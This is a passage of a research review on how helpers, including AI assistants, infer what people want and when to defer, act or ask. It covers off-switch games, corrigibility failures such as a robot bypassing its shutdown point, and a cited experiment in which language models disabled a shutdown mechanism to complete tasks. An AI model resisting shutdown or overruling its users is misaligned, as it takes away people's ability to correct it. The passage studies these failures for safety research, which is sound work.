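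| Persuader | Success when the target's values and knowledge were visible | Success when the persuader had to ask |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 65% | 6% |
| People | 22% | 29% |

Revealing facts at random would succeed at most about 10% of the time. When o3 had to ask questions, it asked fewer than people did (4.7 a game against 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 against 2.5). It was far better than people at using information about the target, but apparently bad at collecting it.

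With human targets who played an assigned role, o3 succeeded 51% of the time even when it had to ask, compared with 34% for human persuaders. The difference between these rates could be due to chance, and the researchers discarded 182 of 413 games because the target's first choice didn't fit the assigned values. But o3 clearly did much better against people than against the program. Moore and colleagues suggest that people respond to rhetoric, which the program ignored, and may also volunteer what they want. A persuader can therefore change someone's mind without having a good model of what that person thinks.

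The study tested only o3, a model from April 2025. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result for a newer model in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*. They asked six models to move people and objects between rooms until particular characters had particular beliefs, such as Liam believing that Ava is in the break room. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to outperform the human participants, although its success varied more from one setting to another.

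In Slater and colleagues' study, GPT-5 controlled everything the characters saw and didn't have to find out what any of them wanted. The result is therefore compatible with a weakness shown by both o3 and GPT-5.4, which acted well on mental states described to them but much less well on ones they had to discover through interaction. GPT-5's record at rock-paper-scissors suggests that the weakness isn't universal. None of these studies of planning and play included GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, which You and colleagues tested on nested beliefs.

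### Ten million choices

Language models learn mostly from what people write, which may differ from what they do. *Centaur* (2024) describes a model of the same name that also learned from people's choices. The researchers further trained an existing language model on Psych-101, a collection of written records of 10.7 million choices made by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments.

Centaur predicted the choices of people it hadn't seen in training better than existing psychological models in almost every experiment, even though many of those models were built for one particular task. Its predictions also generalised to whole experiments that were absent from the training data, which is a harder test. Neural networks had already predicted people's choices about gambles well, but Centaur covers a much wider range of behaviour.

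Critics accept that Centaur predicts well but deny that this explains anything. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur leads away from a unified theory of the mind and towards a model of behaviour without cognition. They add that the Centaur team originally presented it as the first true unified model of human cognition, then softened the claim in the 2025 journal version of its paper.

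*Centaur* argues that a unified theory would have to predict behaviour in any domain, so a model that can do this is an important step towards one. That seems right. If Centaur predicts behaviour in a task better than a psychologist's theory does, the theory is probably missing something, and the psychologist can look for it. But if Centaur correctly predicts that a man will take a risky gamble, the prediction doesn't show whether he enjoys risk or has misjudged the odds.

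Follow-up work by the same group suggests that the chatbots most people use aren't the best starting point for predicting behaviour. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026), the group found that training a raw text predictor to be a helpful assistant makes its choices less like people's. Telling an assistant to play a particular person didn't improve its predictions of individuals.

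### Simulating one particular person

Several research groups and companies build "digital twins", which are language models supplied with detailed information about one real person. Their accuracy can look high simply because most people give similar answers. Suppose people rate a film from 1 to 7, and half of them choose 4, a quarter choose 3 and a quarter choose 5. A common measure scores each prediction from 100% for an exact match down to 0% for the largest possible error. A program that answers 4 for everyone would average 92%, without using any information about them.

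Kinzinger and Hartmann summarise a 2025 evaluation by Peng and colleagues that included this kind of comparison. The evaluation covered 164 outcomes from 19 small studies, whose participants had earlier answered more than 500 questions about themselves.

| What the language model knew about the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full record | 74.8% |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% |
| Nothing | 73.4% |
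| (Random answers) | 62.9% |

Giving a language model hundreds of answers about a person improved its predictions by 1.4 percentage points over giving it no information about them. The answers of these simulated "twins" had an average correlation of only 0.197 with the real people's answers, and they varied less from twin to twin than the real answers did from person to person on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

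Later findings are mostly similar. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, find that digital twins can reproduce the average result of an experiment but show little about who differs from the average. They point out that shuffling a set of simulated answers among the participants would leave the average unchanged. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise finds that predictions on personality questionnaires often stay close to those a model would make for people in general, with GPT-4 a partial exception.

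Twins predict people's answers better when the information about the person is closely related to the question. For example, someone's ratings of similar advertisements may predict her rating of a new one much better than her income and personality do. Kinzinger and Hartmann used a long-running German household survey to build twins of 500 people, then tested them on 183 other questions from the survey. Their best version reached a correlation of 0.590, and more information about a person generally helped. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) reports that twins given a person's past ratings of messages predicted that person's ratings better than standard machine learning did.

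### When a prediction is enough

A café owner deciding how much milk to order needs to know how many customers will come, but doesn't need to know why. If next week will be like last week, a direct prediction is enough and is often the most accurate kind available. In Kim and colleagues' study of pedestrians and drivers, plain copying also beat every model with a reward function.

A language model can handle changed circumstances better than a program that has only copied one person's routine. Its training text includes thousands of descriptions of shops closing and prices rising, so it may predict correctly that many drivers will avoid a new toll. Centaur's success on unfamiliar experiments also suggests that direct prediction can still work when circumstances change somewhat. But whether Ana keeps walking to the far café when the walk gets longer depends on how much she prefers its coffee.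 Text about other people shows only what a typical customer would do, and the results for digital twins suggest that a language model will often predict the typical choice. An estimate of Ana's own preference would be more useful, if the observer has enough evidence to make one.

Even if nothing changes, a friend can't work out how to help Ana from a correct forecast of her walk, because the forecast doesn't separate her tastes from her beliefs. Mistakes raise the same problem. A shop's records show that Mary bought the mouldy chips, and a program trained on thousands of similar purchases would predict the next one correctly, but the purchase doesn't show that she likes mould. To recognise it as a mistake, someone has to separate what she wanted from what she knew, which is close to what the hardest SimpleToM question tests.

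Language models might still help to infer what people want, because ordinary writing is full of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann argued an observer needs. People complain about pushing doors marked "pull", regret what they bought and explain what they had meant to do. A model trained on this text could make a reasonable first guess about what someone wants, but it would probably also learn common errors, such as overestimating how selfish other people are.

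The observer can treat that guess as a prior and then learn from the person's own behaviour. Suppose a language model, given a short description of Ana, puts the chance that she prefers the far café's coffee at 60%. If the observer accepts this, knows that she thinks both cafés are open and assumes β is 1, seeing her walk to the far café once raises the probability to 92%. Seeing her walk to the near one lowers it to 17%. The language model's guess affects his estimate most when he has seen little of her behaviour, which is also when he is least able to notice that the guess is wrong.

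## Acting on an uncertain belief about what someone wants, or deferring to them

Ana's friend is 60% sure that she prefers the far café's coffee, based only on the language model's guess. He is thinking of ordering her a month's supply of the café's beans. He could place the order, drop the idea, or show Ana the order and let her decide. The last option is deference, which means leaving the decision to the person whose preferences are at stake.

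*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this choice with a robot in place of the friend. The robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot's only aim is to do what is good for her, but unlike her, it doesn't know how much the action is worth to her. This makes the model an assistance game, in which a helper shares the person's reward function but has to learn what it is.

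### How often can the person be wrong?

Say the beans are worth 10 to Ana if she prefers the far café's coffee and −10 if she doesn't. If the friend places the order, Ana gains 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If he drops the idea, she gains nothing. If he shows her the order and she always judges correctly, she gains 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because she accepts the beans only when she wants them.

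But Ana can make mistakes too. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

When e is below 0.4, asking her is better than placing the order without asking. The surer the friend is of what she wants, the fewer mistakes she must make for asking to be the better choice.

| How sure the friend is | Value of ordering | Value of deferring | Defer if Ana is wrong less than |
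|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10e | 40% of the time |
| 80% | 6 | 8 − 10e | 20% of the time |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 − 10e | 5% of the time |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, he should therefore defer if she is wrong less often than he is.

The friend therefore does worse if he is overconfident. Suppose Ana is wrong 20% of the time, and the friend feels 95% sure but is right only 70% of the time. He orders without asking, which is worth 4 on average, when deferring would have been worth 5. He also does worse if he is underconfident. If he is right 95% of the time but feels only 60% sure, he defers and gets 7.5 on average instead of 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that people will find an overconfident robot hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective. In their calculations, the robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified.

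If Ana never makes mistakes, deferring to her is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better whenever her friend thinks the beans could be either good or bad for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any belief the helper might have, and compare the result to the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value. Ana's answer is useful only because it depends on what is good for her. If lightning switched a robot off at random, the robot would gain nothing by waiting to see whether it struck.

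They also give a formula for the case where the helper's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of deferring over the next best option is

σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

The slope is how much more likely the person is to allow the action when it is worth slightly more to her, and Pr(correction) is the chance that she overrules the helper's best guess. The second term is the loss her corrections would cause if they were random. The first term is larger when the helper is less certain and when her decisions depend more on what the action is worth. The first term is small for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, because it is clear where the car should go and the toddler can't judge its driving. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

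When they allow for mistakes, they assume the person is noisily rational (their β is the inverse of the one used here). If Ana's β is 0.1, she misjudges the beans 27% of the time, but misjudges something worth 50 or −50 less than 1% of the time. This assumption makes deference look safest when the stakes are highest. That seems too optimistic, because people rarely choose a pension or an operation and may know little about the options.

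People may also refuse good suggestions more often than they accept bad ones, or the reverse. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, model this with separate error rates for good and bad actions. Suppose the friend is 95% sure about the beans, so that ordering is worth 9. If Ana never accepts beans she doesn't want but refuses one in ten orders she would have liked, deferring is worth only 8.55. If she accepts everything she wants and half of what she doesn't, deferring is worth 9.25. A confident helper therefore has less reason to defer to someone who often refuses good suggestions than to someone who often accepts bad ones.

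### When disobedience helps

A helper who has seen many of Ana's decisions may be able to correct an occasional bad one. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns what a person wants only from her orders. In each round, the robot receives an order and either follows it or does something else. The paper defines the robot's obedience as the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage as how much better off the person is, on average, than if it had followed the order.

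The app that committed Ana to the far café every morning illustrates both. She would have chosen the far café on 88% of mornings, so the app's obedience is 88%. If her trips to the near café are mistakes, the app's autonomy advantage is 0.24, because it raises her average from 2.76 to 3.00. It can achieve this only by overruling her, since a helper that always obeys can do no better than its orders.

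Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model of the person never does worse, on average, than one that always obeys. After each order, the robot updates its beliefs about her preferences and takes the action with the highest expected value. It can always follow the order, so it disobeys only when it expects another action to be better. It always obeys a person who never makes mistakes, but if she does make them, it eventually obeys only the orders that are best for her. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can improve on obeying her, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

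The proof doesn't apply if the robot's model is wrong. If Ana goes to the near café for reasons the app can't observe, the app's autonomy advantage is −0.13, because she would have averaged 3.13 by choosing for herself. Milli and colleagues found a similar reversal in simulations when the robot's list of features left out some the person cared about. The robot disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient one. Adding irrelevant features to the list did much less harm. The robot obeyed more than necessary at first, but it still did better than a blindly obedient one and eventually gained as much as it would have with the right list.

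For example, suppose a coffee machine considers only cup size when modelling Ana's preferences, and assumes that each extra millilitre is either always good for her or always bad. Her best cup must then be the largest or the smallest, so the machine treats her order for a medium as a mistake. If it also considered how close a cup is to medium, the machine could explain the order. If closeness to medium turned out not to matter to her, the machine would gradually learn to ignore it.

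### Giving the person the benefit of the doubt

The robot's method of learning also affects how often it obeys. A maximum-likelihood learner chooses the preferences that make the person's orders most probable, ignoring its prior beliefs. Suppose a robot starts out 90% sure that Ana likes both coffees equally, which would make the near café better for her, and 10% sure that she prefers the far café's coffee. She then orders coffee from the far café. On the earlier figures, the probability of that order is 11.9% if she likes both equally and 88.1% if she prefers the far café's coffee. Bayes' rule raises the chance that she prefers the far café's coffee from 10% to 45%, so a Bayesian robot still brings coffee from the near one. A maximum-likelihood robot obeys because 88.1% is higher than 11.9%.

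Milli and colleagues prove that a maximum-likelihood learner follows a noisily rational person's first order if any preferences on its list would make that order the best one. The proof requires a limit on how strong the preferences can be, because otherwise no estimate is the most likely. No other robot that acts on an estimate of her preferences is more obedient to her first order. A wrong β doesn't change what the maximum-likelihood learner does, but it can change what a Bayesian robot does, because β determines how much weight the robot gives an order relative to its initial beliefs.

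They use this to detect missing features. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, and checks whether it would have obeyed each one if it had been the first. If its list of features is adequate, it should almost always find that it would have obeyed. The coffee machine would fail this test after a few orders for a medium, and would obey Ana from then on. In the simulations, a trial of ten orders improved the results when features were missing, and when none were missing the robot did as well as it did without a trial.

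These results come from simulated people whose mistakes follow the softmax. The app also can't learn about a feature that made no difference during the trial period. If its first ten mornings with Ana are all dry, it won't learn that she prefers the near café when it rains.

### Confident and wrong

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions a debate about whether this approach to disobedience is desirable or a flaw. Critics mainly worry that a helper will stop deferring once it becomes confident, even if it is wrong.

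*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a small chance of a misleading answer can make acting better than deferring. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so it is 90% sure that she would benefit. Booking is worth 40 on average, and deferring is worth 40.5 if her answers always reflect her preferences. But if more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading, perhaps because Rob mishears her or she is deceiving herself, Rob does better by booking without asking.

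Rob could still ask Alice and then decide for itself. But if 2% of her answers are misleading, it would book the hotel even if she said no. A helper can therefore value information about someone's preferences without deferring to them. Neth accepts that ignoring Alice can be rational if Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But making a helper uncertain was meant to avoid having to specify exactly what people want, and specifying the right initial beliefs may be just as hard.

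*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example where the helper's uncertainty doesn't help because it is about the wrong thing. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an older name for assistance games.) A robot can take a safe action worth 1 to the person, or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign, so that the robot values the risky action at 54 when it is really worth −50. A robot with this error always takes the risky action, because it calculates a value of either 2 or 54, both greater than 1.

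The person loses 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. She can never gain more than 2, so she would be better off without the robot, whatever orders she gives. Letting her order it to shut down doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey. If its programmers instead make it obey shutdown orders automatically, she can tell it to take the safe action and shut it down if it doesn't. This is worth 0.9 on average.

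Deference may also fade in a correctly programmed helper. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute about this between two AI safety groups, Eliezer Yudkowsky's MIRI and Stuart Russell's CHAI. The objection is that a helper that has learned all it can about someone's preferences learns nothing more from her attempts to stop it. It might also resist her before then, to stay switched on and finish learning.

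A defender would seem right to reply that people lose nothing when a helper stops deferring if it has learned their preferences correctly. But people want to be able to stop a helper mainly in case it hasn't. In the discussion of *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an adviser on that work imagines an AI convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. If she asks for chocolate, it might conclude that she is biased against admitting how plain her tastes are.

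### Making the helper easier to correct

Some failures of deference can be fixed by giving the person another way to respond. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes a game with 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 to the person and the other worth 1. The robot proposes the bad action first, and the person tells it to shut down. This shows that the first action is bad, but the robot could still learn about the second in the remaining 99 rounds, so it stays on. Letting her also answer "wait" solves the problem, because she would say that if she wanted another proposal. A shutdown order then means that nothing the robot could do would benefit her. But she has to know this, and the robot has to trust that she does.

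A helper can also treat what the person does as a message. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot taking turns to build a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the shape she wants needs the next block at the side. The robot thinks she probably wants an L, which needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order.

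She puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted the L would do this half the time, and someone who wanted the other shape would always do it, so her move is twice as likely if she wants the other shape. If the robot was more than two thirds sure about the L, it still thinks the L is more likely and finishes it. No other move of hers would have stopped it. But a robot that expects her to choose moves that reveal her goal would infer that she doesn't want the L, because she didn't put the block on top, and it would build the right shape. Interpreting her moves this way could mislead the robot if she wasn't trying to signal anything, although Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that it would still give her more control over the result.

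Neither remedy would fix the reversed sign in Carey's example. He recommends a small, separate shutdown module that programmers can check thoroughly, so that it works even if the rest of the system is faulty. The module would also have to work when the robot has a reason to avoid it. In one of his examples, the robot takes a route that bypasses the only place where the shutdown order works.

### When the person can't compare the options

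All these examples assume that one option is better for the person. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, also consider people who can't rank two options. In a signalling game, one player knows something that the other has to infer from a message. Here the person sends the robot a set of comparisons, for example between risottos made with different amounts of butter. The robot uses them to estimate how much she would like a new recipe, then decides whether to use it, keep the old one or let her choose.

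They confirm the earlier results in this setting. If the person sometimes makes random mistakes, a robot that is certain of her tastes never does best by deferring. An uncertain robot may do best by deferring, depending on how its uncertainty compares with her mistakes. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 imperfect comparisons. A robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred, whereas robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. This is a reason not to reduce a belief about someone's preferences to a single best guess.

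In another version, the person can't tell two recipes apart if they are nearly equally good. Letting her choose then has a range of possible values, with a small penalty for her indecision. Suppose deferring could be worth anything from 4 to 6, and using the new recipe is worth 5. A robot that judges deferring by its highest possible value defers, while a more cautious one that judges it by its lowest uses the new recipe, so a cautious rule can lead to less deference.

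A person may also be unable to rank two options because they differ in ways she can't weigh against each other, like the democratic country and the richer one. If she has to choose anyway, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A sequel, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), proves that she will then look irrational to the robot. That gives the robot a reason to defer to her less, although she hasn't made a mistake. The paper recommends letting people say that they can't compare the options.

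*The Specification Trap* (2025) goes further and argues, much as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do, that someone with values like these may have no true utility function for the helper to learn. If so, the helper can't justify deferring to her as a way to discover her true ranking. But it still has a good reason to let her decide, because there is no such ranking for anyone else to act on.

### Best guess, deference or caution?

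The best argument for acting on an estimate is that a well-informed helper can make better decisions than the person would, as Milli and colleagues prove. If the friend knows that Ana always regrets the third coffee of the day, he may serve her better by not offering it. Acting on an estimate is also sometimes the only practical choice. Relatives can't defer to an unconscious patient, and few people want a robot that asks permission before rinsing each plate.

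The best argument for deferring by default is that a helper can't easily tell when its own model is wrong. To decide whether to trust Ana's judgement over its own, it has to estimate how often it makes mistakes, and if it bases that estimate on a faulty model, the estimate will be faulty too. The robot with the reversed sign would calculate that it was right to ignore her. If Ana makes the final decision, she can catch mistakes that the helper doesn't know are possible. She may also care about making her own choices, a benefit that isn't included in the value of the beans. In the long term, Milli and colleagues favour robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but they think robots should err on the side of obedience for now.

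The sequel by Benavoli and colleagues proposes giving a shutdown order priority over every other goal, so that no benefit from finishing a task could justify ignoring it. They cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to complete a task. The experiment shows that the problem is real, but it didn't test robots built to be uncertain about what people want.

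A helper who distrusts his probability estimates can instead look for an option acceptable under every plausible preference. Suppose the friend is buying Ana a drink and can't reach her. He is 95% sure she wants ordinary coffee, but she may have given up caffeine on her doctor's advice.

| What he brings | If she wants ordinary coffee | If she has given up caffeine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coffee | 10 | −20 | 8.5 |
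| Decaffeinated coffee | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary coffee has the best average, but decaf has the best worst case. Decaf also limits how much he can regret his choice, since at worst it is 4 below the best option, while ordinary coffee could be 26 below. Ordinary coffee has the best average only if the chance that she wants it is above 87%, so decaf is a sensible choice if his 95% is a rough guess that could easily be ten points too high.

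Caution works only if the helper can say which preferences are plausible. If he takes seriously the possibility that Ana always does what she least wants to do, there may be no safe drink. Caution also won't protect her if he leaves out the possibility that she has given up caffeine. Neth adds that agents who give extra weight to the worst case sometimes prefer not to receive free information, because it might mislead them. Such a helper could refuse to ask Ana what she wants for fear of a misleading answer.

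### What should change the choice

Higher stakes don't always favour deference. Suppose the friend is 95% sure that something would be worth 10 to Ana, and Ana misjudges such things 20% of the time.

| Loss if he is wrong about her | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Value of doing nothing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 7.5 | 0 | Act |
| 100 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 0 | Defer |
| 1,000 | −40.5 | −2.4 | 0 | Do nothing |

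Her judgement is a useful check on his when a mistake would cause a moderate loss. If the loss would be very large, the chance that they are both wrong is enough to rule out the action, so he should look for better evidence or a safer option rather than just ask for her approval.

It can be reasonable to act on much weaker evidence when the action can be reversed. If Ana can return the beans at a cost of 1 after tasting them, placing the order at 60% confidence is worth 5.6, because a wrong guess now loses only 1. Deferring is better only if she is wrong less than about 6% of the time, compared with 40% when she couldn't return them. At the other extreme, Neth uses Russell's example of an AI system that stops climate change but permanently turns the sky orange. Nobody could correct that mistake, so the system would need much stronger grounds for acting without asking first.

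The person's competence depends on what she knows as well as how well she reasons. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code that would delete files from a woman's computer. Only she knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

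| Her operating system | Value of running old code | Value of running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, her best policy is to approve only if she has version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The assistant does better if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which is worth 1.75. She reasons perfectly in both cases, but she doesn't know which code she is approving. Garber and colleagues prove that if one party knows everything relevant that the other knows, that party can safely make every decision, so she could decide if the assistant could tell her which code it had. They also find cases where giving the person more, but not all, of the information makes it best for the assistant to defer less often.

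Finally, a helper's confidence should count for more if it comes from evidence that could have shown he was wrong. The observer who watched a short-sighted woman walk to the nearer reward grew more certain with every walk, because each one fitted his mistaken model. A friend who has correctly predicted Ana's walks for a year may likewise be no better at choosing her presents. He would learn more from how she reacted to things he had already chosen for her. If she has returned three of the last ten, he should assume he is wrong about 30% of the time, however sure he feels about the beans.

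## Deciding when to ask

When Ana's friend showed her the order for coffee beans, we ignored the time it would take her to answer. A friend who asked about everything would take up so much of her time that they would soon be no help. Whether a question is worth asking depends on its value of information, which is how much knowing the answer beforehand is expected to improve the final decision.

Suppose an assistant is 70% sure which of two things a user wants. The right one is worth 10 to her and the wrong one is worth 0. If the assistant acts on its best guess, she gets 7 on average. If it asks first and she answers correctly, she gets 10, so the answer is worth 3. Being asked takes up her time and annoys her, which subtracts 1 and leaves her with 9.

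Now suppose she can correct a mistake, but doing so lowers her payoff by 2. If the assistant acts first, she gets 10 in 70% of cases and 8 in the other 30%, an average of 9.4. This is better than asking, which always gives her 9 because every question lowers her payoff by 1.

| If the assistant guesses wrong | Value of acting first | Value of asking first | Best choice | Ask if the assistant is less sure than |
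|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mistake is permanent | 7 | 9 | Ask | 90% |
| She can correct it at a cost of 2 | 9.4 | 9 | Act | 50% |

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give the general formula for the value of asking question a after a conversation h:

V(a | h) = E[ max E[U(y) | h, a, o] ] − max E[U(y) | h]

Here y is what the assistant produces, U(y) is its worth to the user, and o is her answer. Each maximum is over everything the assistant could produce. The first term is the best it could do after hearing her answer, averaged over the answers she might give, and the second is the best it can do now. The question is worth nothing if the assistant would produce the same thing whatever she answered.

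### Why a confidence threshold wastes questions

A common alternative is to keep asking until uncertainty about what the person wants falls below a fixed threshold. Researchers usually measure this uncertainty as entropy, in bits. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, and four have 2 bits.

Suppose Ana's friend is fetching her a takeaway coffee. He is 90% sure that she wants milk (0.47 bits of uncertainty), but has no idea in which of four places she will drink it (2 bits). If he asks questions until less than 0.5 bits remain, he will ask only where she will drink it, which makes no difference to what he buys. If the right coffee is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 0, asking about milk would have raised the coffee's expected value from 9 to 10.

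### REVOIR

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant called REVOIR that uses a language model to estimate the value of a question. When a user makes an ambiguous request, REVOIR takes these steps:

1. It lists several hypotheses about what the user means, and weights each by how well it fits the conversation so far.
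2. It drafts a response and estimates how good this would be under each hypothesis. The weighted average is the value of acting now.
3. It writes several possible questions. For each one, it simulates the user's answer under each hypothesis, updates the weights, drafts a new response and estimates its value.
4. If the user will be able to correct a mistake, it simulates her corrections in the same way and adds the expected benefit to the value of acting.
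5. It subtracts the costs, and asks the best question only if that is worth more than acting.

It repeats these steps after each answer. In the question-answering test, it estimates the chance of a correction by subtracting the weight of its leading hypothesis from 1. If that weight is 70%, the estimated chance of a correction is 30%, as in the first example.

The researchers tested REVOIR in two settings. One was household tasks, such as making an omelette in a text-based kitchen. A simulated user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first, and the score was the share the assistant satisfied. "Familiar" users below are those whose preferences the researchers had used for training or as examples.

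| Assistant | Preferences satisfied, familiar users | Preferences satisfied, new users | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Reasons step by step, with no special method | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2.3–2.4 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.5–9.8 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22.2–22.4 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2.0–2.1 |
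| Knows the preferences already | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

With examples, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of preferences, against about 44% for the fine-tuned assistant, and asked about a fifth as many questions.

How the system represents what the user might want seems to matter at least as much as its rule for when to ask. The version in the table estimates the probability of each possible preference separately. Another version used the same rule but considered only complete sets of preferences. Without examples, it satisfied 33 to 36% of preferences, no better than ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

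The other test used ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. A language model graded the final answers from 0 to 1. These are the results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with REVOIR at its most economical setting:

| Method | Questions, if the first answer is final | Score | Questions plus corrections, if the user can correct it | Score |
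|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers immediately | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Reasons step by step | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Asks until uncertainty is below a threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| REVOIR | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |

When the user could correct mistakes, REVOIR asked only one question on average and relied on her corrections for the rest. The threshold method took five times as much of her attention as REVOIR and scored lower. Ordinary reasoning scored about the same as REVOIR here but needed about twice as many exchanges.

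With GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, ordinary reasoning did worse than REVOIR. The model was tested at five levels of reasoning effort, and above the "low" setting it asked very few questions while its answers improved little. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models put the extra effort into writing a better answer, and little of it into considering whether a question would help.

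With more than minimal reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better by answering immediately than with any interactive method, apparently because it listed the actor in each version of the film. The grading didn't penalise long answers, though a user might. Covering every interpretation is also impossible for many tasks. For example, an assistant can't book every flight a user might have meant.

The users in both tests were language models. As a partial check, the researchers asked people to read 89 of the question-answering conversations and judge whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 cases. But they accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, so real users may correct an assistant less often than simulated ones.

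REVOIR also looks only one question ahead. It can miss a question that is useless alone but valuable in combination with another.

### Unknown preference, unclear situation or missing fact?

The person isn't always the best source of the missing information. Suppose an airline customer asks for a "later" flight. Only she can say whether she means later today or later this week, but the assistant can look up her ticket number. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 19,022 cases from a test of customer-service assistants and found that 89.1% concerned facts about the world and 10.9% the user's wishes. The proportions would presumably be very different for someone choosing a birthday present.

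Their method lists several interpretations of the customer's goal and predicts the assistant's next action under each. It then splits the total uncertainty about that action into two parts:

total uncertainty = disagreement between interpretations + average uncertainty within each interpretation

If "later today" and "later this week" are equally likely and call for different searches, the disagreement is 1 bit, and the assistant should ask. If both interpretations leave the assistant equally unsure which of the same two actions to take, because it doesn't know whether her ticket allows changes, the disagreement is 0 but 1 bit of uncertainty remains within each, and it should check the ticket.

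The full method completed 28.2% of tasks, compared with 23.6% for the best earlier method and 17.4% for the same model with no such method. It also used fewer steps than either. These tests used small models and simulated customers, though the method also raised a stronger model's success rate from 37.1% to 48.2%. The method measures uncertainty about which action to take, so it wouldn't ask where Ana plans to drink her coffee. But it still uses thresholds and doesn't account for how bad a wrong action would be.

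*What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (An, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes between kinds of uncertainty, using the example of a home assistant that controls the blinds. If the assistant knows only what most people like, it should ask whether this user usually wants the blinds closed in the afternoon sun. If it knows her habits but not what she is doing, it should ask whether she is working at her screen. If a sensor is temporarily unreliable, it can wait for another reading.

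Sometimes she has no fixed preference. Suppose she has closed the blinds on one afternoon out of two. The assistant puts the chance that she wants them closed at 50%, and a question about her habits could change this estimate a lot. If she has closed them on 100 afternoons out of 200, the estimate is still 50%, but the same question would hardly change it. An and colleagues argue that the assistant should then stop trying to find a single preference and choose something she can easily reverse. This seems sensible, although asking what she wants right now might still be worthwhile. Their paper proposes this approach but reports no experiment.

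### Preferences that appear during the task

People may also discover what they want only after seeing the options. *ACCORD* (2026) tests assistants on 100 shopping and 100 travel scenarios with four kinds of preference. The user might have a firm preference that she hasn't mentioned, such as her shoe size, or a flexible one. She might want something unavailable, such as a colour that is out of stock, and have to settle for another. Or she might realise she wants running shoes with a carbon-fibre plate only after the assistant mentions them.

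The best of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, received these average scores out of 1:

| Kind of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Firm but unmentioned | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unavailable | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Appears during the task | 0.23 | 0.65 |

(Flexible preferences earn partial credit even when the assistant fails to satisfy them, which raises their scores.)

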